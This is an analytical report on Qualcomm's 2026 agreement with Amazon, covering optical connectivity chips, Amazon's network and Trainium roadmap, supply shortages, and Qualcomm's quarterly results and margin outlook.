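Press reports differ on what Qualcomm will supply. NAND Research describes "1.6T optical connectivity modules", and CircleID describes optical-connectivity "systems". ITPro's *Qualcomm and Amazon team up on AI chip development, optical networking* refers to "networking hardware". Qualcomm's own phrase, "optical connectivity solutions", could mean any of these.

Qualcomm is more likely to be supplying chips than finished optical modules. It named only SerDes and optical DSPs for this part of the agreement, and the connectivity products Pialis described to investors were also chips and circuit designs. Specialized manufacturers such as InnoLight, Eoptolink and Coherent usually buy the DSP, add the lasers and other optical parts, and sell the finished module. A hyperscaler can tell them which DSP to use.

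Modules cost far more than the chips inside them. At assumed prices of $150 for a DSP and $1,200 for a complete module, the fat-tree network above would need $39 million of DSPs or $315 million of modules. The value of the optical business therefore depends heavily on which of the two Qualcomm is selling.

Who buys the DSPs may also affect Amazon's warrant. If a module maker bought them, Amazon would pay the module maker rather than Qualcomm. AMD's warrant to OpenAI counts purchases by approved third parties, but CircleID's account of Qualcomm's filing mentions no such rule. Unless Amazon buys the DSPs directly or the contract counts indirect purchases, optical sales may do little to help Amazon earn Qualcomm shares.

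Qualcomm also sells the optical DSPs differently from the custom inference chips. In LSEG's transcript of the July call, Amon lists SerDes connectivity among the company's "merchant platforms". Selling the same DSP to several hyperscalers should allow a higher profit margin than Qualcomm expects on custom chips, although the company hasn't published a margin for connectivity.

### Amazon's network

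Amazon has been moving away from the fat tree. In a paper published on 21 May 2026, it described a flatter design called Resilient Network Graphs (RNG), which it had been installing since late 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Inside Amazon’s new data center network architecture* (2026). RNG's routers, which direct traffic much as switches do, connect directly to one another in a nearly random pattern instead of through a hierarchy of edge and core switches.

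According to InfoQ's *AWS Replaces Fat-Tree Data Center Networks with Random Graph Theory* (2026), mathematicians showed in the early 1990s that random connections make networks efficient and resilient. This is because the number of routers within reach grows very fast with each additional link. If each router has links to 32 others, data can reach 32 routers over one link, up to 992 more over two and up to 30,752 more over three. In a network of 5,000 routers, almost any two are therefore within three links of each other. In a fat tree, data going between distant machines has to travel up through the layers and down again, crossing four links between switches.

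With shorter routes, each transfer uses less of the network's optical capacity. InfoQ reports that RNG needs 69% fewer routers. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon unveils 'Resilient Network Graphs' data center network* gives Amazon's figures of up to 33% more throughput and 40% less power for the network. These improvements come from the layout and don't depend on which company makes the optical chips.

Random wiring is hard to install because technicians would have to sort out millions of fibers. Amazon's *The radical network redesign* describes the problem as avoiding "a gigantic hairball". Amazon's solution was optical hardware that produces the random connections automatically and uses no power. Such hardware can't amplify the light, and every connector loses a little of it, so the modules at both ends need enough margin to tolerate the loss.

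However, Amazon's AI clusters may not use RNG. Tom's Hardware calls RNG the default for most AWS workloads, but InfoQ says it is the default for most new data centers without GPUs. It is unclear whether that includes Trainium clusters. Qualcomm presented its optical links as part of AWS's AI infrastructure, so many of them may go into a network other than RNG.

For AI clusters, Amazon needs 1.6T modules that use little power and rarely fail. If 0.5% of the 262,144 modules in the fat-tree example failed each year, technicians would have to replace three or four a day. A failed link can delay every chip waiting for data from the other side. AWS's own network protocol, scalable reliable datagram (SRD), reduces the effect of a failure by sending data over many paths at once. But SRD can't replace the lost capacity, so a new DSP supplier still has to show that its chips are reliable in large numbers.

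Amazon also needs a secure supply of DSPs. Deutscher reports that in June 2026 Amazon agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware from the fiber maker Corning. A DSP shortage would leave some of that fiber unused, so Amazon has good reason to approve another supplier even if it is satisfied with its existing ones.

### Marvell, Broadcom and other suppliers

Marvell and Broadcom lead the market for optical DSPs. Marvell entered it in 2021 by buying Inphi, a pioneer of PAM4 chips, and announced its first 1.6T optical DSP in 2023. Qualcomm planned to start producing its own 1.6T chips more than three years later. Marvell and Broadcom also make Ethernet switching chips, so they can test a DSP with their own SerDes at the other end of the electrical connection.

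Marvell's 2024 agreement with Amazon already covers optical DSPs and came with a warrant, so Amazon can earn shares from Marvell or Qualcomm when it buys directly from that company. Credo also sells optical DSPs, but its warrant to Amazon has fully vested.

Qualcomm can still win orders, because optical modules are easier to change than AI chips. If two modules meet the same standard, Amazon can swap one for the other without redesigning the switch or its software. It still has to test the new module with each type of switch, which takes months, but developing a custom chip takes far longer. Amazon could just as easily reduce its orders from Qualcomm if Marvell or Broadcom offered a better DSP.

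### Links that don't need a DSP

Demand for optical DSPs could shrink even as the number of optical links grows, because some manufacturers leave the DSP out of the module. In this design, called linear pluggable optics, the switch's SerDes drives the modulator through a simple amplifier. If the DSP uses half of a 25-watt module's power, removing it would cut the module's energy use to about 8 picojoules per bit, although the SerDes would need some extra power to take over part of the DSP's work.

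The SerDes must then correct all the distortion from the circuit board, laser, fiber and detector without the signal being regenerated along the way, which is difficult at 200 gigabits per second per lane. The operator also has to match each switch to modules that work well with it, which makes it harder to change suppliers. A compromise keeps the DSP for sending but removes it for receiving, which saves less power but leaves more margin for error.

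A bigger change is co-packaged optics, in which the manufacturer puts the optical parts in the same package as the switch or AI chip. The electrical signal then travels a few millimeters instead of crossing the circuit board to a module, so it needs much less cleaning up and no separate DSP. The main drawback is that repairs are harder. A technician can replace a faulty plug-in module in a minute, but a fault inside the package may mean replacing the whole switch. Some designs therefore keep the lasers, among the parts most likely to fail, in a separate plug-in unit. Co-packaging also ties the buyer to the switch maker's choice of optics.

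Both approaches still need a SerDes, so Qualcomm would not lose the whole market. But the SerDes is part of the switch or AI chip, and Broadcom and Marvell use their own in the switches they sell. Qualcomm would benefit mainly if a customer licensed its SerDes or if Qualcomm supplied the chip itself, as it may be doing with Amazon's custom silicon. Pialis also told investors that his team had worked on silicon photonics (making optical parts on silicon) for more than five years and had interfaces for co-packaged optics. Marvell also pursued optical technology by agreeing to buy Celestial AI.

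Faster links, however, may make signal processing more important. Pialis expects coherent-lite to connect computing clusters inside data centers "when PAM4 runs out of steam". Coherent links depend heavily on DSPs, so a shift to them would favor companies that already make DSPs. Pialis did not say when he expected this shift, and Qualcomm still planned PAM4 products for 2028.

### The deal disclosed in November 2026

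Qualcomm announced another optical customer two months after the Amazon agreement. Wheatley (2026), in *The chips are down*, reports that Amon told analysts on the November earnings call about a recent deal with an unnamed global hyperscaler for optical connectivity chips. Neither Wheatley nor Baburajan (2026), in *Qualcomm FY2026 Revenue Falls 2% to $43.24 Billion*, gives the deal's value, data speed or delivery date.

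The customer that Qualcomm left unnamed in November is very probably not Amazon. Baburajan lists two customers for Qualcomm's connectivity products, "including Amazon", so there is one other company. Qualcomm had also named Amazon as an optical customer in September, so it would have had little reason to withhold the name later.

The identity of the unnamed hyperscaler in June is less clear. Pialis said then that one large customer had already chosen the 224-gigabit products. If the November customer was new, the June customer must have been Amazon, since Qualcomm has only two hyperscaler customers for its optical chips. The June customer may instead have signed a further deal in November, with Amazon becoming a customer in between. Either way, Qualcomm had both customers by November, so its optical chip business did not depend on Amazon alone.

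## Amazon's chip strategy since the agreement

Since September 2026 Amazon has said much more about its own chips than about Qualcomm's. Its third-quarter results, released on 29 October, list Qualcomm as a customer, among more than twenty organizations that had signed new AWS agreements, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI (Amazon, 2026). The entry probably refers to the cloud services that Qualcomm had said it would use to design chips. In the chip section of his opening remarks on that day's earnings call, Jassy discussed Graviton and Trainium but not Qualcomm.

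### Demand and chip revenue

AWS's revenue rose 39% from a year earlier to $46.0 billion, its fastest growth in almost five years. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue. Jassy said on the call that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, which works out to about 2.25 million a year.

In July, Jassy said that AWS would be short of capacity in both 2026 and 2027 (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). By late October, customers had booked the capacity for 2026 and most of 2027, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop 2026).

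Jassy said that the chip business was still growing by triple-digit percentages, and that customers' revenue commitments for Graviton and for Trainium had each grown more than twentyfold in a year. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) gives his remarks in Chinese translation. Commitments are contracts for future use, so they can grow much faster than revenue. *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* (Schultz, 2026), an article for Amazon on 19 October, repeated July's figure of more than $25 billion for the annual revenue rate.

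Short-term capacity on the previous generation of Trainium was selling for more than in the first half of the year. Older chips normally get cheaper, so the higher price shows how scarce capacity was, regardless of what customers thought of the chip. Jassy also said that Amazon's chips had saved customers more than $2 billion in the quarter. That figure, like the earlier claim about Trainium2, probably depends on rental prices that Amazon sets.

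Amazon's largest AI partners also expanded their business with AWS. Bedrock added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, among other models. Bedrock's customers don't choose the chips that run the models, so these additions don't show how much of either company's work runs on Trainium.

### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Jassy confirmed on the October call that Amazon intends to start selling Trainium for use outside AWS in late 2027. Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies*, thinks the terms Jassy left out may matter more than the ones he gave.

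In December 2025, Amazon moved Annapurna into a separate group under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy rather than to AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman. Xie and colleagues point out that this lets Amazon treat chips as a business with its own profits and losses.

Selling chips to outside customers would also make Amazon's chip business look larger, because Amazon could record the full price at once instead of collecting rent over several years. When the business's annual revenue rate was just over $20 billion, Jassy estimated in his 2026 letter to shareholders that the rate would be about $50 billion if the business sold that year's output to AWS and other buyers. But AWS cannot rent out the Trainium chips that Amazon sells, so a shortage that lasted into 2028 would give Amazon another reason to look for more production.

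### Amazon's own decode chip

At its re:Invent conference on 1 December, AWS introduced Trainium3SR, a system that splits inference the same way as AWS's arrangement with Cerebras. Trainium3 handles prefill, and a new Amazon chip with SRAM on the processor handles decode. AWS opened the system to selected customers as a limited preview and promised more capacity over the following months, according to Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. Trainium3SR appeared before the delayed Cerebras system.

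Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, its new open-weight model. Ergo generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. The higher speed is for a "Turbo" mode, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System With Ergo Output Up to 2,200 Tokens* (2026).

Xie and colleagues report that Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion weights, of which it uses 55 billion for each token. At one byte per weight, generating 2,200 tokens per second requires reading 121 terabytes per second, the combined rated speed of 25 Trainium3 chips. The requirement is lower if the system checks several guessed tokens each time it reads the weights, a common way to speed up decoding.

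Qualcomm expects 133 terabytes per second from a single AI250 card, but it does not plan to provide samples until mid-2027. By then Amazon should have been using its own fast decode system for about six months.

SRAM does not solve the problem of capacity. All 1.1 trillion weights must be accessible because computing the next token may require any of the experts. At one byte each, the weights would fill 25 of Cerebras's wafers, which hold 44 gigabytes apiece. Four-bit numbers would halve the number of wafers, and AWS announced a new encoding for them at the same conference. HBC could still be useful because its planned capacity is larger.

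### Trainium4, Graviton5 and more Nvidia GPUs

AWS also raised the targets it had set for Trainium4 a year earlier, from six to ten times Trainium3's arithmetic speed on four-bit numbers and from four to five times its memory bandwidth, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). Production systems are due from the second half of 2027. The Trainium4 figures in the table are calculated from AWS's ratios, apart from the number of chips.

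| | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 4.9 TB per second | about 24.5 TB per second |
| Most chips in one linked system | 144 | 1,152 |
| Memory bandwidth of that system | 706 TB per second | about 28,000 TB per second |
| Time for one chip to read 70 GB of weights | 14 milliseconds | about 3 milliseconds |

Trainium4 will be much better at decode than Trainium3, but its arithmetic speed will increase by twice the factor that its bandwidth does. Its break-even point for four-bit work will therefore double, and a separate decode chip will still make sense beside it.

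AI agents helped with the design. 智东西 reports that AWS had them run hundreds of experiments in parallel to reduce power use, and that this work took less than a week instead of months. One important circuit became 30% more energy-efficient. If results like this are typical, Amazon will need less outside help with circuit design, though it will still need wafers, packaging and testing.

For general computing, AWS launched new Graviton5 servers and the seventh generation of its Nitro cards. Nitro v7 handles up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times as much as the previous version, so one card can use the full capacity of a 1.6T optical link like those in the Qualcomm agreement.

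Amazon is still buying Nvidia chips. Garman said that AWS had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would install 2 million more over two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). That is one million a year, about 45% of the rate at which AWS was installing accelerators in October. AWS also began offering servers with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, which Garman said were two and a half times as fast at inference as the previous GB300 systems.

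### A second manufacturing route

The capacity shortage is the best evidence that Amazon wanted another way to get its own designs made. With its volume of wafer orders, Qualcomm could add to the capacity Amazon gets through its existing partners, and the warrant rewards payments for manufacturing services.

Another supply route also limits the damage from a delay. If one supplier delivered a tenth of Amazon's accelerators and fell three months behind, AWS would be about 56,000 accelerators short at its October rate of installation. Customers were taking capacity almost as soon as AWS installed it, so AWS would lose revenue on most of the missing accelerators.

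The timing of Trainium3SR gives this account some circumstantial support, because Amazon introduced the new inference chip in the same quarter in which Qualcomm expected its first revenue from the agreement. The match is only suggestive, since Dotson describes the chip as Amazon's own development and names no outside supplier. Qualcomm's low margin is also inconclusive. An SRAM chip needs little or no HBM, so memory passed on at cost would not explain the margin, but a role limited to layout and production would.

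Qualcomm's contribution would be modest at first. In the earlier example, $1 billion would buy 250,000 chips, equal to about 11% of the number of accelerators AWS installs in a year. Qualcomm also faces shortages, so Amazon gains supply only to the extent that Qualcomm can get wafers, memory and packaging that Amazon's other partners could not.

### A new kind of inference hardware

In its announcement, Qualcomm singled out inference, which has become the larger part of AWS's AI business. If Amazon wanted hardware it could not build itself, HBC would be the obvious attraction.

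This explanation became weaker at re:Invent. Amazon now has its own fast decode chip, an arrangement with Cerebras for another, and a Trainium4 with five times the bandwidth of its predecessor. Amazon must have been developing Trainium3SR long before September, since Xie and colleagues' firm described it to subscribers in early October. So when Amazon signed with Qualcomm, it knew it would soon have its own decode chip.

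Amazon could still use HBC in later generations, most plausibly for very large models that would need too much SRAM. It could then offer SRAM systems to customers who pay for the highest speed and HBC systems to those who want fairly fast answers at a lower price. By then Amazon would be comparing HBC with Trainium4 or a successor.

### Bargaining power

Amazon has a strong interest in lower supplier prices. Xie and colleagues quote founder Jeff Bezos's remark "your margin is my opportunity" to explain why Amazon might sell chips in competition with companies that charge large markups. The same reasoning applies when Amazon buys chips. Duprey sees the agreement as making Qualcomm a second supplier alongside Broadcom, which would let Amazon compare bids for each generation of chips.

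How much this pressures a supplier depends on how easily it could replace Amazon's orders. Duprey reports that Broadcom expects about $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027. Even if Amazon bought the maximum from Qualcomm, an average of $6 billion a year, and cut its Broadcom orders by the same amount, Broadcom would lose about 5% of that revenue. It could probably sell the capacity to someone else while AI chips are scarce. Amazon has more leverage over Marvell and Alchip, whose work overlaps more closely with what Qualcomm seems to be doing. Amazon's leverage will also grow if the shortage ends.

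Trainium is Amazon's main leverage against Nvidia. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Trainium3 matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 on the total cost of producing tokens. This is much better evidence than Amazon's own claims, because it comes from a public benchmark and doesn't depend on Amazon's rental prices. The paper credits the result partly to Amazon's "ultra low cost supply chain" and partly to the chip's design. The GB300 is already Nvidia's previous generation, so Amazon will need to keep that cost advantage, and a cheaper layout or production contract with Qualcomm would help.

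Amazon still plans to buy 2 million GPUs. Many customers have software that runs on Nvidia's chips and want to keep using it, and the Qualcomm contract doesn't change that. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the agreement has won Amazon better terms from any supplier without seeing contract prices from before and after September. Lower prices seem more like a side effect than the main purpose, since getting enough chips is currently a bigger problem for Amazon than getting discounts.

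### What another supplier costs

The cost to Amazon depends mainly on whether Qualcomm is making an Amazon design or supplying a new architecture. A chip with Trainium's computing circuits can run Trainium's software no matter which company lays it out. Amazon would still have to pay for another set of masks, test the finished chips and teach a second supplier how the design works, but its customers and most of its programmers would notice no difference.

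A new chip architecture needs its own compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip. Engineers also have to write fast routines for the most common calculations, then check that models give the same answers as before. Schultz says moving PyTorch code to a new chip used to take months of rewriting and revalidation, and that engineering time is many companies' largest expense.

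Amazon has spent years making it easier to run existing software on Trainium. In October it released TorchNeuron, open-source software that lets developers run PyTorch programs on Trainium by changing one setting. Amazon tests every new build on hundreds of thousands of models. Chen and colleagues agree that software was once a huge obstacle for Trainium and no longer is. But TorchNeuron doesn't let those programs run on a Qualcomm accelerator, so Amazon or Qualcomm would have to do similar work for that chip. Bedrock could hide the change of chip from customers, but Amazon's engineers would still have to get the software working on it.

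Fixed costs like these are worth paying only if Amazon buys enough chips:

Purchases needed per year = extra fixed cost per year / saving per dollar of purchases

If a new architecture occupied 600 engineers at $500,000 each, it would cost Amazon $300 million a year. If Qualcomm's chips were 5% cheaper than the alternative for the same work, Amazon would have to buy $6 billion of them a year to break even, which is the highest average annual spending that the warrant rewards. Counting the warrant as a further 2% discount lowers the break-even amount to $4.3 billion. If Qualcomm only manufactured a chip that Amazon designed, and the extra cost were $50 million a year, Amazon would break even at $1 billion a year without the warrant.

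Using different kinds of chips also splits the fleet. Schultz, writing for Amazon, praises hardware that can run inference at busy times and training at quiet ones, because specialized machines may sit idle. Suppose two services each need 100 machines at their busiest and 60 the rest of the time, and their busy hours never overlap. A shared fleet would need 160 machines, compared with 200 for separate fleets. Specialized machines would therefore have to be at least 20% cheaper for the same work to make up for the idle time.

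Jassy wrote in his shareholder letter that Trainium would eventually save Amazon tens of billions of dollars of capital spending a year. Most of that saving comes from replacing other companies' accelerators with Amazon's own, which Amazon can do with or without Qualcomm. Amazon gains from adding Qualcomm only the difference between Qualcomm's terms and those of its other partners, plus whatever it earns from chips it would otherwise have received later or not at all.

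## Qualcomm's results and outlook since the agreement

On 4 November 2026 Qualcomm published its first results since the agreement, for the quarter that ended on 27 September. Qualcomm expected revenue from Amazon to start only after that quarter, so its forecasts are more informative about the Amazon business than the results are. The table uses figures from Baburajan, Prior (2026), in *Qualcomm's (NASDAQ: QCOM) Chip Margins Crater*, and 凤凰网's *高通发布2026财年四季度财报，汽车业务单季营收增 89%* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results.

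| | September quarter 2026 | Change in a year | Fiscal 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted revenue | $10.44 billion | −7% | $43.24 billion | −2% |
| Chip revenue | $9.02 billion | −8% | $37.21 billion | −3% |
| of which phones | $5.14 billion | −26% | $24.07 billion | −13% |
| of which cars | $1.99 billion | +89% | $6.00 billion | +52% |
| of which other connected devices | $1.89 billion | +4% | $7.13 billion | +8% |
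| Licensing revenue | $1.30 billion | −7% | $5.56 billion | none |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $2.17 | −28% | $10.54 | −12% |

Quarterly phone revenue fell by $1.8 billion, and growth in car chips replaced about half of that. Besides losing Apple's orders, Qualcomm faced a shrinking smartphone market. Worldwide smartphone shipments fell 22% in the third quarter of 2026, the steepest year-over-year fall on record for any quarter, according to the research firm IDC, cited by Baburajan. IDC expects no recovery before 2028.

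For the December quarter, Qualcomm forecast revenue of $10.4 billion to $11.2 billion, including $9.0 billion to $9.6 billion from chips, and adjusted earnings of $2.15 to $2.35 a share. In the same quarter a year earlier, it had revenue of $12.25 billion and earned $3.50 a share (Qualcomm, 2026). At the midpoints of the forecast ranges, revenue would be 12% lower and earnings per share 36% lower.

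### Conflicting press reports

Wheatley writes that Qualcomm's data-center revenue "rose to $650 million during the quarter", meaning the September quarter. But Baburajan, Prior and Ehsan (2026), in *Qualcomm's CEO Says Chipmakers Are in an "Extreme Shortage"*, all give $650 million as the minimum Qualcomm expects in the December quarter.

The $650 million in data-center revenue is a forecast. In June Qualcomm estimated its data-center revenue at $0.3 billion for all of fiscal 2026, so $650 million in the last quarter alone would have been more than twice the estimate for the year. The published figures for phones, cars and other devices also add up exactly to total chip revenue, so any data-center sales are already included in one of those lines. They would most naturally be counted under other devices, but that line grew by only about $80 million in a year.

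In *Qualcomm (NASDAQ: QCOM) Faces Its First Real Data Center Test On February 2*, Prior reports that Qualcomm began shipping AI processors for cloud data centers in October. He adds that the business had not yet appeared in any reported quarter. This is true of the new AI chips but slightly overstated for the business as a whole, because Qualcomm had owned Alphawave's connectivity business since December 2025.

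Revenue beat analysts' expectations by about 3% on the adjusted measure and 2% under GAAP, based on the consensus figures given by Prior ($10.11 billion) and by Moadel (2026) in *Qualcomm Sinks 11% as Soft Profit Guidance and Handset Slump Overshadow Beat* ($10.12 billion). Wheatley instead reports that revenue missed a consensus of $10.48 billion. That number is probably a mistake, because he also uses it for both the following quarter's consensus and the midpoint of Qualcomm's forecast, which is actually $10.8 billion. He also reports that revenue rose 8%, when it fell.

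Phone revenue, however, fell short of the $5.25 billion analysts expected, and Moadel reports a gross margin of 52.4%, against an expected 53.2%. For the December quarter, the midpoint of Qualcomm's revenue forecast was above the consensus of $10.6 billion, but the midpoint of its earnings forecast, $2.25 a share, was below the consensus of $2.32.

### What the $5 billion target requires

Qualcomm kept its target of $5 billion in data-center revenue for fiscal 2027. If that revenue is $650 million in the December quarter, the first of the fiscal year, it will have to average $1.45 billion in each of the other three quarters to meet the target, more than twice the first-quarter figure.

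The company also expects revenue to grow every quarter and to reach an annual rate of $7 billion by the end of the fiscal year. If that rate means four times the final quarter's revenue, revenue in the September quarter of 2027 has to be $1.75 billion, which leaves $2.6 billion for the two quarters in between. The table shows one path that meets all these conditions.

| Quarter | Data-center revenue | Increase on the quarter before |
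|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $0.65 billion | |
| March 2027 | $1.15 billion | $0.50 billion |
| June 2027 | $1.45 billion | $0.30 billion |
| September 2027 | $1.75 billion | $0.30 billion |
| Fiscal 2027 | $5.00 billion | |

Revenue has to grow early in the year. If it rose from $0.65 billion to $1.75 billion in three equal steps, the year's total would be $4.8 billion, and it would be only about $4.6 billion if revenue rose by the same percentage each quarter. Under Qualcomm's June schedule, its AI accelerators ramp up only from 29 March 2027, so most of the increase in the March quarter must come from custom chips and connectivity. A one-quarter delay in either would be hard to make up before September.

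Before the results, analysts expected $539 million of data-center revenue in the December quarter, about a sixth less than Qualcomm's minimum forecast.

Data centers also account for most of Qualcomm's planned growth outside phones. The company expects non-phone revenue to rise by more than 60% in fiscal 2027. Non-phone chip sales were $13.1 billion in fiscal 2026, so 60% growth would add $7.9 billion, about $4.7 billion of it from data centers. Amon told Reuters that non-phone revenue would "replace Apple entirely". The increase would slightly exceed the roughly $7.5 billion in revenue that came from Apple in fiscal 2026, although custom chips earn a lower margin.

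### How much depends on Amazon

Qualcomm has not published a figure for custom chips alone. Prior reports that two large cloud customers account for the bulk of the $5 billion, so together they should bring in at least $2.5 billion. Qualcomm said in June that each would spend more than $1 billion.

Amazon's share is also unknown, but the available statements give rough limits. In *Supply Bottlenecks, Not Weak Demand* (2026), Prior calls Amazon the largest contributor to Qualcomm's data-center pipeline. If Amazon is also the larger of the two customers in fiscal 2027, it will spend more than $1.25 billion. It will spend less than $4 billion, because the other customer accounts for at least $1 billion. Even $4 billion is well below the $6 billion a year Amazon would have to average to earn the whole warrant.

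The exact figure may stay private for some time. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, but $4 billion would be about 9% of Qualcomm's likely revenue for fiscal 2027.

Prior describes the Amazon work as combining Qualcomm's connectivity technology with Amazon's own intellectual property. This supports the view that Qualcomm is helping to produce an Amazon design rather than selling Amazon a version of Qualcomm's accelerator. Prior's description of the business as "committed customer demand" through fiscal 2029 is less reliable because, as Ehsan notes, the $60 billion is a ceiling.

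The two writers also disagree about how much of the $15 billion target for fiscal 2029 current customers already cover. Prior says most of it depends on Amazon and Meta, whereas Ehsan says current customers, including Meta, cover about half. If Ehsan is right, Qualcomm still needs about $7.5 billion more in annual revenue from new customers or larger orders by existing ones.

### Supply limits

Amon blamed supply for holding back the data-center business. "We don't have a demand issue; it's a supply issue," he told analysts on 4 November, according to Wheatley. At a conference on 12 November, he said the industry was in an "extreme shortage" of wafers, assembly capacity and substrates, the small circuit boards that hold dies inside a package. At a later event held by the bank UBS, he said the $5 billion reflected what Qualcomm could deliver rather than what customers wanted.

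Yet Amon had told investors in June that Qualcomm had secured the wafers and memory for its $5 billion target, and on 12 November he said again that it had the supply it needed. The statements are compatible if Qualcomm has secured enough to meet the target but cannot get enough to exceed it. The shortage would then explain why Qualcomm has not raised the target, but it would not be a good reason for missing it.

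Outsiders cannot check how much demand Qualcomm is turning away. Amon named no suppliers and gave no lead times or capacity costs, and Ehsan points out that a company with targets to defend has a reason to describe demand as overwhelming. The claim is believable for Amazon because AWS is short of capacity and could probably install more chips if Qualcomm delivered them. That shortage is weaker evidence of demand for products that customers had not yet seen working, such as the C1000.

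Slow access to power could also delay sales. Amon said that energy projects determine the pace of AI construction. If a data center has to wait for its grid connection, its owner may postpone chip deliveries even though chips are scarce.

Export rules are a further risk. Prior writes that export regulations were changing when Amon defended the targets at the UBS event, and that Amon said he was not changing any part of the fiscal 2027 forecast. Amon's remarks in July had not ruled out that the second custom-chip customer was Chinese. If it is, new restrictions could put more than $1 billion of the $5 billion at risk, though Amon evidently did not expect that.

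### The fall in chip margins

Profit before tax in Qualcomm's chip division fell from 29% of revenue in the September quarter of 2025 to 24% a year later. In dollars, it fell by about $0.7 billion, to $2.2 billion. Lower sales explain roughly a third of the fall, and the lower margin the rest. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein said the "margin outlook is lousy".

The main causes of the fall were rising prices for wafers, packaging and memory, and the loss of phone sales, which left less revenue to cover fixed costs. Engineering work on data-center products may also have added to research costs, which this measure of profit includes. Low-margin sales of custom chips cannot have contributed, because Qualcomm began shipping the chips only after the quarter ended.

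As a remedy, Qualcomm announced price increases in July for its chips, including those for phones, as ケータイ Watch's *クアルコム、スマホ向けチップ「Snapdragon」値上げへ* (2026) reports. It expects the full benefit in the second half of fiscal 2027, which begins on 29 March. But phone makers, who are already cutting production, may respond by buying fewer chips or cheaper ones.

Palkhiwala expects gross margin to recover to 48–50% by the March quarter. This must be the chip division's margin, since the whole company's was already 52.4%. Licensing costs Qualcomm little to provide, so chips account for almost all of the company's cost of sales. That puts the chip division's gross margin at roughly 45% in the September quarter, so Palkhiwala is forecasting a gain of three to five percentage points in two quarters, before the price increases take full effect.

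Custom chips will pull in the other direction. Suppose Qualcomm sells $8.65 billion of other chips in the December quarter at a 45% gross margin, and $650 million of data-center chips at 35%:

| | Without data-center chips | With data-center chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip revenue | $8.65 billion | $9.30 billion |
| Gross profit | $3.89 billion | $4.12 billion |
| Gross margin | 45.0% | 44.3% |

Qualcomm earns $230 million more gross profit even though its margin falls. The effect would be larger by the March quarter. If data-center chips made up 12% of chip revenue, the other chips would need a margin of about 50–52% for the average to reach Palkhiwala's range. If his range excludes custom chips, a margin of 48–50% on the other chips would be enough.

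Rising wafer costs and custom chips both lower Qualcomm's gross margin, but they affect its profit differently. If wafers cost more and prices stay the same, Qualcomm earns less on every chip it sells. Adding lower-margin custom chips still raises profit as long as the gross profit from them exceeds the extra research and administration costs.

Amon repeated at the UBS event that the Amazon work should raise the operating margin. At a 35% gross margin, custom chips would lift the chip division's operating margin above its current 24% only if research and administration cost less than 11% of custom chip revenue. Qualcomm does not publish these costs separately for custom chips, so investors have to rely on management's word.

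For the next few months, the evidence favors Rasgon. At the midpoints of Qualcomm's forecast, revenue would be 3% higher in the December quarter than in the September quarter and earnings per share 4% higher, so profitability would hardly change. Licensing revenue should rise by about $0.1 billion. If licensing earns the same 77% pretax margin as a year earlier, that rise would provide most of the extra profit, and chips would add little despite the new data-center sales. Any recovery in chip margins would have to start in the March quarter.

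### The share price and the next results

Qualcomm's shares fell more than 6% in after-hours trading on 4 November and were down 11% the next morning, at $153.54. The results were only part of the reason for the 11% fall. Insider Monkey's *Here's Why Barclays' Tom O'Malley Kept a Sell on Qualcomm (QCOM)* describes 5 November as Wall Street's worst day in 19 months, when the S&P 500 lost 4.4% and chip stocks led the fall. The after-hours drop came before that sell-off, so it is the better measure of how investors judged the results.

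By 12 November the shares had recovered to $177.14, above their level before the results, but by early December they had fallen to $165.68, about a third below their May high. At that price, Amazon would gain about $17 million by exercising its right to buy the 3.75 million shares that vested at the start, at an exercise price of $161.26. On the morning of 5 November, it would have gained nothing by exercising because the shares were below that price.

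Qualcomm will report its December-quarter results on 2 February 2027, according to Prior. The results will show whether data-center revenue reached $650 million. That figure combines custom chips with connectivity, so it will not show Amazon's purchases unless Qualcomm reports them separately.
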